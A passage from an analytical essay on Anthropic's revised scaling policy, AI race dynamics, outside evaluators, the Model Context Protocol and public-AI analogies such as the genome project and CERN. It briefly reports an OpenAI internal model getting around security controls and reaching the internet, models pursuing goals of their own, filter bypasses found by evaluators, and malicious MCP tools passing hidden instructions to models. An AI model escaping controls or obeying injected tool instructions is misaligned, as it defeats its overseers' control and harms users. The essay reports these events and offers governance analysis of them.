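Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on every developer, so one company's pause might not reduce it. If Anthropic stopped and others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to study the newest models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps this reasoning and adds that "this situation has not yet arisen".

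The company also argued that the old policy gave it a reason to deceive itself. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a long pause, so everyone involved had an incentive to find that it hadn't. This pressure was already real two weeks before the rewrite, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed one of the old thresholds, the ability to fully replace a junior researcher. But it said this was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 removed that threshold.

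Nobody knew how to meet some of the later requirements, either. The old policy implied that Anthropic would eventually have to protect its weights from the best-equipped governments, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said that the highest level of security was not currently possible. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* also gives a political reason, quoting the company as saying that policy had "shifted toward prioritising AI competitiveness and economic growth".

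Anthropic committed to keeping its existing protections against biological weapons whatever its competitors do, but it moved more demanding measures, such as security against government hackers, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Its policy also requires it to make a serious effort to match any competitor that adopts a better safeguard at a similar cost.

Two new kinds of document are meant to make up for the lost promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals with dates, which Anthropic describes as ambitious but not binding. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its filters that worked at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal in October, about three months early. Anthropic assessed the result itself, though it had said in advance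 how it would do so.

Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover its released models and the riskier of the models it uses only internally, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to the danger that a model might pursue goals of its own, and includes a review of the argument by Claude, the model being assessed. If Anthropic's main justification for going ahead is that competitors are creating the same risks, its board and the trust must approve the report.

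### Whether the revision was an improvement

Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, disliked the revision at first but came to mildly favour it. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They valued the roadmaps and risk reports, and noted that no other frontier company explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

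Critics still had serious objections. They argued that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report admitting the danger would cause far less alarm than a pause. They also said the company would mostly be "grading its own homework" and could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of safety staff. If the problem was that no company could act alone, they argued, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

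Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treating the change as a matter of trust and saying that Anthropic had gone back on commitments people had relied on. Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always allowed for revisions and exceptions. The text did allow for them, but employees had repeatedly told outsiders that the policy was binding, and Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct this impression.

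Anthropic's reasons for the change are better than its past explanations of the old promise. A pledge that covers events nobody can foresee is hard to write well. Still, the promise required little of Anthropic while its models were far from the thresholds, and the company withdrew it as the models came close. That matters when deciding how much to rely on the next promise.

### What the companies did next

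In June 2026 Anthropic still opposed pausing alone. Quartz (2026) reported the company's view that a pause by one laboratory would do little except change who was in the lead, and that a real slowdown required several companies in several countries to stop together and check on one another. The same month, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Dario Amodei's call for mandatory testing of powerful models, which partly addressed Williams and Freund's complaint about regulation.

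In November Anthropic said it had reached one of its own thresholds, which its revised policy defines as the point at which AI systems doing AI research double the pace of progress. If more computing and better methods would normally make models nine times more powerful in a year, doubling the pace would make them 81 times more powerful, or two years' growth in one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the stock-market filing of 10 November, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold by itself.

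The old policy might have required Anthropic to pause at this point. The new one requires it to pursue better security, closer monitoring of its own AI systems and outside review. Anthropic must delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and it makes that judgement itself.

Yet on 30 November Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model follows people's intentions and values), according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a more powerful new model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

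According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI had delayed training first, in September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. On the day he announced it, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

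Williams and Freund feared that competitors would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. There is little evidence of this so far, partly because some competitors had weakened theirs before Anthropic did. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without them. Earlier that year, Google DeepMind had described its security levels as recommendations that would work only if the whole field adopted them.

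Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the six-week delay, so investors don't seem to have minded it. But rumours of a breakthrough in codebreaking were also circulating, so the rise is hard to interpret. A year's delay would test investors' patience much more.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei justifies having a safety-focused company at the frontier by arguing that it can make competitors safer too, which he calls a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes three ways this might work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, they may copy its practices to attract staff and customers, and detailed public reports on risk give governments and citizens information they can act on.

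Amodei's best example is recruitment. When a candidate joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of these conversations, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since a few hundred researchers can make a large difference to an AI company and many of them care about safety. But the evidence is his own recollection, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies.

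The argument is weakest for expensive measures. Companies copied the safety policy, which takes a small team a few months to write. They also adopted filters against biological weapons, which cost more but affect few paying customers. No company has committed to security that would stop a determined government. Anthropic once implied that it would, but now only recommends it. Job applicants and customers are also unlikely to notice whether a company has such security.

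This kind of pressure also works slowly and misses companies whose staff and customers don't ask for safety. A single careless developer could cause a disaster even if all the others had improved. Amodei accepts that competition alone isn't enough, and the legislation he proposes would cover everyone. He also acknowledges that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the field.

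Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and that in November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement declaring that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading.

### What outside evaluators can change

METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, test models they neither build nor sell. Their findings have led companies to make some specific changes. In 2025 the British institute and its American counterpart found ways around the filters on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic redesigned part of the system so it would not have to patch each weakness separately. The British testers also reported more than a dozen problems with OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, which led OpenAI to strengthen its filters and enforcement.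 These accounts come from the companies themselves, which had little to gain from inventing flaws in their own products.

In both cases the evaluators reported a specific fault that engineers could fix without delaying a product for long. Evaluators have a much harder time changing a company's judgement about how dangerous its work is. On 5 November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

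Anthropic declared the threshold met five days later, but METR may not have prompted the decision. An earlier version of the stock-market filing had already said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. The final decision also rested on expectations about future models, whereas METR was writing about existing ones.

Evaluators also depend on the company for access and for permission to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a large amount of private data. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and METR was free to disclose the cuts and publish its overall conclusions, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

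Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators based inside the company, who have access similar to an employee's. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposes that they track how much of its research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee those systems, and how it allocates its computing power. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators at every frontier company, but for now Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

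### The Model Context Protocol, which rivals wanted

Anthropic has had a much easier time spreading a technical standard. In November 2024 it released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a free specification for connecting AI models to other software, such as a calendar or a company's database.

Before MCP, developers usually had to write a separate connection for each pairing of an assistant and a tool. Five assistants and 200 tools would need 1,000 connections. With a shared standard, each assistant and each tool needs only one, for a total of 205. The assistant requests a list of available actions from a tool's server, the model selects one, and the server carries it out and returns the result. This works the same way whichever company made the model.

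OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and a few weeks later Google said it would do the same. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation that it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the Linux Foundation. This reassured competitors that Anthropic could not later change the terms to suit itself.

OpenAI took about four months to adopt MCP, slightly longer than it took to publish a safety policy after Anthropic did. But a safety policy is easier to loosen than MCP is to abandon, because the company's products still work as before and may reach customers sooner. A company that abandons MCP loses its connection to thousands of tools, and its customers notice the same day.

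Anthropic gained from MCP too, because every new tool made Claude more useful. Anthropic did not have to persuade anyone to give something up for the public's benefit, so the protocol's success is weak evidence of whether competitors would follow it on safety. MCP also created some new risks. The first version had no standard way for a remote server to check who was connecting to it, and a malicious tool can still pass hidden instructions to the model that uses it.

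## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Rival companies adopted MCP because it saved them work, much as hosting companies adopted free certificates. Writers who cite the older cases as precedents for AI usually want something harder to achieve. Some want a public model to match the companies' own, built the way public laboratories built the genome sequence. Others want an international laboratory like CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva.

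### The genome project as a pattern for public AI

In *An AI for humanity*, a talk to the European Commission, Goodson (2023) called for an international, publicly funded model that anyone could use. Goodson, who runs an AI start-up, argued that technology companies had taken human knowledge without permission and were selling access to it, as Celera had hoped to sell access to the genome. He said that OpenAI, like Celera, had begun by promising openness and then become more closed. He also said that Britain's plan to test companies' models was like limiting the Human Genome Project to checking Celera's data for errors.

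The two companies are comparable, but their products differ. There is only one human genome to sequence, so a free copy took away most of what Celera had to sell. A free language model is a different product from ChatGPT, and people keep paying for whichever works better. Goodson was also too dismissive of testing. The British institute has since found faults that companies then fixed.

Lilian Coral, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, uses the genome project as a guide to AI policy. She wants a meeting like the one in Bermuda to set rules for releasing models, an open public model for civic institutions, and generous funding. She writes that Congress spent $3.8 billion on the genome and got $796 billion of economic activity. The $796 billion figure comes from a 2011 study funded by the foundation of Life Technologies, which by then owned Applied Biosystems. It counts the activity of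 a whole industry, some of which would have existed anyway, so it is a poor measure of the return on the public money.

She writes that governments agreed at Bermuda to release the data, but scientists made the rule, and it held because their two main funders required it. Her account omits the funders' role, which matters most for AI because AI companies get their money from investors and sales. A similar meeting could set rules for models built with public funds, but those rules would apply to hardly any frontier models.

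### A CERN for AI

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to build machines that none of them could afford alone. According to Chatham House, some academics and policymakers favor an AI research coalition with the same scale and collaborative spirit. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has promised a research council along these lines. *CERN for AI*, a version of the proposal from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues that Europe can't rely on foreign companies or on regulation alone, and that competing in large models costs too much for Europeans to attempt separately.

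The Centre for Future Generations thought the laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to match the leading companies by 2026. Analysts expected each to cost $60,000 to $70,000, for a total of at least $12 billion before buildings and power. European countries have now agreed on a much smaller project. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of just over €1 billion for a public-private laboratory due to start work in the second quarter of 2027. Anthropic would spend that much on computing in less than two weeks at its recent rate.

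Money aside, the laboratory's purpose is often unclear. Wright compared several proposals and could not tell whether they were meant to make AI safer or more capable. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, favours a version of the idea, but points out in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that a project could either replace private development or exist alongside it. He was also unsure whether to keep using the name.

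That choice decides whether a CERN for AI would slow the race or add another competitor to it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, seems to have in mind one that would slow it. At Davos in January 2026, he was asked whether he would support a pause if every other big company agreed to one. He said "I think so" and talked about scientific collaboration as human-level AI approached (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

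CERN never had to compete with companies, because high-energy collisions have no commercial market. Physicists who want to study them go to Geneva, while an AI researcher can go to a company that pays far more. CERN can also publish its results, but an AI laboratory would have to guard a model that could help someone make a weapon. For its own AI work, CERN has partnered with the French company Mistral.

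Some critics think the proposal addresses the wrong problem. They think the world needs enforcement more than research, and that a treaty with inspections would do more good.

### Copying a sequence and applying a safeguard

Once one group had finished the genome, everyone had it. A safety technique described in a paper is also available to everyone, but it reduces the risk only from models whose developers use it. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons don't stop someone from getting help with such weapons from another company's unfiltered model.

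In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this kind of good with a circular island where each resident builds the stretch of sea wall in front of their own land. The lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. AI safety depends a little less on the worst company, since each careful one removes a source of danger, but the worst still matters most. Suppose nine developers each have a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and a tenth has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one accident is 17.8%. Making the nine careful developers ten times safer lowers it to 10.8%, while bringing only the tenth down to 1% lowers it to 9.6%.

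So a safety-focused developer has to change what its competitors do, and how hard that is depends on what it asks of them. For example, two companies might be deciding whether to adopt a shared way of connecting models to other software. The profits in this example are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| Shared standard | B adopts it | B keeps its own |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts it | A 10, B 10 | A 3, B 5 |
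| A keeps its own | A 5, B 3 | A 5, B 5 |

If A expects B to adopt the standard, A earns 10 by adopting it too and 5 by refusing. If A expects B to refuse, A would earn only 3 by adopting it alone. Once both have adopted it, neither wants to leave. The hard part is getting started, and an organisation can help by writing the specification, giving it away and using it first.

Now suppose each company has to decide whether to hold back its next model for six months of safety work.

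| Costly restraint | B waits | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 8, B 8 | A 2, B 12 |
| A launches | A 12, B 2 | A 5, B 5 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by launching: 12 instead of 8 if B waits, and 5 instead of 2 if B launches. B faces the same choice, so both launch and earn 5, though each would have earned 8 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Waiting to set a good example would not help A, because B would still earn more by launching.

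A law can make waiting the better choice by fining companies that launch. Neither company ever gains more than 4 by launching, so a fine of 5 is enough in every case. If the regulator catches only half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 8. California's maximum of $1 million per violation looks small by this test, since Anthropic was taking in that much about every eleven minutes in May 2026. At that rate, the European Union's maximum of 3% of worldwide annual revenue would have come to about $1.4 billion for Anthropic.

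A large buyer can reward waiting instead. If the government gives every company that waits a contract worth 5, both will wait. If they would have to share a single contract worth 5, they won't both wait, because when B waits, A earns 12 by launching and only 10.5 by waiting too. One company will wait and get the contract, and the other will launch without it.

Companies that face the same choice every year might manage without either. If A breaks a truce, it gains 4 at once but loses 3 in every later round, because B will stop waiting as well. Those later losses deter A only if the chance of another round is always at least four in seven. A company that expects the first self-improving AI to settle the contest for good has little reason to keep the truce, because it expects no later rounds.

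The second table may be too pessimistic about what the companies want. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed a worldwide suspension of frontier development, on condition that no competitor used it to get ahead, and that OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes employees, some of them senior executives, asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

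If A fears an accident enough to prefer waiting together over launching alone, its payoff for launching alone should be less than 8, not 12. A then needs no fine, only proof that B is waiting too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whatever other companies did, partly so that someone could verify any later agreement, but it left common limits on the speed of progress to coordination between companies, with government support where the law is an obstacle. A company gains from saying it would rather wait together than launch alone, whether or not that is true.

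### No finish line, and much less money

The public genome laboratories knew in advance what would count as finished. After they finished in April 2003, keeping the sequence free cost little, and no rival could release a better human genome the following year. Coral concedes that AI has no such clear end point.

Linux, Landsat and Let's Encrypt have no end point either, so a contest without one need not be hopeless. But the cost of staying in frontier AI multiplies every year, whereas Let's Encrypt could run on a few million dollars because certificates did not have to keep getting better. Some smaller AI projects are more like the Human Genome Project in that they can be finished. A completed collection of texts in a neglected language, for example, can be used for decades. A test for dangerous abilities falls in between, because it can be finished but becomes less useful as models improve.

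The public genome project could also match or outspend Celera while the two were racing. Public and charitable AI projects have a tiny fraction of the leading companies' money, so their position is more like Signal's than the genome project's. They can invent something and hope that a much larger company copies it.

### Whether a safety-focused company speeds up the race

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The accompanying announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe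 AI Company* (2026), accuses the company of trying to consolidate power. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) adds that the organisers cited the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February.

*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week. They include the founders of groups that campaign for a pause and Guillaume Verdon, whose movement wants AI built as fast as possible. David Haussler, whose student assembled the public draft of the human genome, also signed. A coalition this broad shows that many kinds of people distrust Anthropic, but its members can hardly all agree that racing is wrong. The statement also does not make the older and more serious charge that safety-focused companies speed up the race by joining it.

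In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could realistically stop the development of AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. OpenAI's research then showed other developers how to make faster progress. Dario Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, and in January 2020 he and several other future founders of Anthropic published measurements of how predictably language models improved with more data, parameters and computing. Even so, according to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Google's leaders resisted pooling their computing for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022.

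Anthropic had a version of Claude ready that summer but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI started one anyway when it launched ChatGPT in November. Critics can take this as proof that the technology Amodei helped build was bound to start a race, while defenders can take it as proof that Anthropic's restraint was real. It also shows that one company's delay does little to prevent a race if another company launches.

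The genome's history supports the critics. Celera's arrival probably brought the public draft forward by a year or more, and few people minded, because an early genome did no harm. An entrant that sped up AI in the same way would leave less time for safety work. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, was leaving Anthropic because he thought the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. Anthropic answered, in The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had been the first to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, but this does not address whether it is speeding up AI development.

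Amodei thinks Anthropic's influence on other companies outweighs any acceleration it causes. He has listed decisions that cost the company money, as evidence that it means what it says. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It includes delaying the Mythos model, supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, but suspects that other considerations forced several of them. In any case, such sacrifices are evidence of Anthropic's motives and don't settle the dispute, which is about its effect on everyone else.

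Anthropic's defenders also say that safety researchers need the newest models. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, while today's are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a good reason for safety researchers to work closely with frontier models, but a weaker reason to found a company that builds them, now that Anthropic itself gives outside evaluators the same access as an employee.

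People most often reply that others would build the technology anyway. This is probably true, since several rich companies and at least two governments want it, but it is unclear how soon they would have built it. The argument also justifies too much, since it has now led to three competitors: OpenAI, whose founders did not trust Google; Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI; and xAI, which Musk started because he trusted neither OpenAI nor Google.

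Nate Soares, who signed the statement, makes a moral argument that does not depend on settling any of this. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he does not know whether it is right to build something so dangerous because you think you can do it more safely than others, but he is sure that anyone who does so must also do everything they can to change the circumstances. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the company winning the race should set the pace. Amodei says he wants a law to settle that, but Mowshowitz judged that a draft bill Anthropic gave to Congress was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

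Company records would do most to settle the argument about speed. Historians can tell that Celera hurried the public genome project because they have records of what the project's leaders told one another at the time. Minutes or emails could likewise show whether OpenAI or Google brought forward a launch, or bought more chips, because of something Anthropic released. Musk's lawsuit has already made some of OpenAI's early emails public. Companies could test Amodei's claim about recruits by asking candidates why they turned down offers and comparing the answers with the dates when the companies changed their own practices. For research, someone could list the safety methods that competitors took from Anthropic and check how many could only have been developed with a frontier model.

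Public scorecards are of limited use because a ranking can't show whether the whole industry is improving, or why. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Another limitation is that the institute's chair and president both signed the statement against Anthropic. The index does record that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, which runs against a race to the top.

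On the evidence so far, OpenAI did much more than Anthropic to start the race, and Anthropic has probably sped it up somewhat since. Anthropic has also helped spread the cheaper safety practices. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger, and even with good measurements, people would disagree about how many months of lost time a better safeguard is worth.

### The projects nobody remembers

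People tell the stories of the genome project and Linux because they ended well, which also weakens any lesson drawn from them. In 2005 the French and German governments announced Quaero, a search engine to rival Google. Germany pulled out the next year, and hardly anyone remembers the project. The nonprofit One Laptop per Child promised a $100 computer for schoolchildren, but the laptop cost nearly twice that and sold a small fraction of the number planned. Mozilla's phone operating system lasted about three years.

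The distortion can be large. Suppose public and nonprofit groups start 200 projects to compete with companies, and 10 succeed. If writers remember nine of the 10 successes but only one in 20 of the failures, their list will have nine successes and nine or ten failures. About half the projects on the list succeeded, but the true success rate is 5%.

Proposals that never got funded are even easier to miss, and the genome project was nearly one of them. According to Issues in Science and Technology, two biologists testified against it at a Senate hearing in July 1990, and one prominent sceptic had estimated that it would take a hundred years.

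A fairer sample would start from lists made before the results were known, such as a research agency's grants from a given year or the new projects on a software-hosting site. A researcher would pick out those meant to compete with something companies sold or were developing, draw a few hundred at random, and decide in advance how to measure success, for example by whether a project is in use after ten years or has changed its competitors' behaviour. The researcher should do the same for commercial start-ups of the same age, because most of them fail too. Charles Schweik and Robert English did part of this for open-source software. They classified more than 100,000 projects on the site SourceForge and found that developers had abandoned most of them.

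Judging the methods also requires studying failed projects. If abandoned projects used copyleft licences as often as successful ones, the licence explains little of their success. The studies of Celera's genes, Landsat images and laboratory mice largely avoid this problem, because they compare restricted and free material within one field and don't depend on which projects became famous.

It is also hard to draw general rules from AI, because there has been only one race to build it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that scholars who compare AI with nuclear weapons have the same trouble, since they too rely on a single history. It also defends using such a history as a warning. A warning doesn't require a representative sample. Landsat alone shows that a government can sell off a public service before anyone has found paying customers for it.
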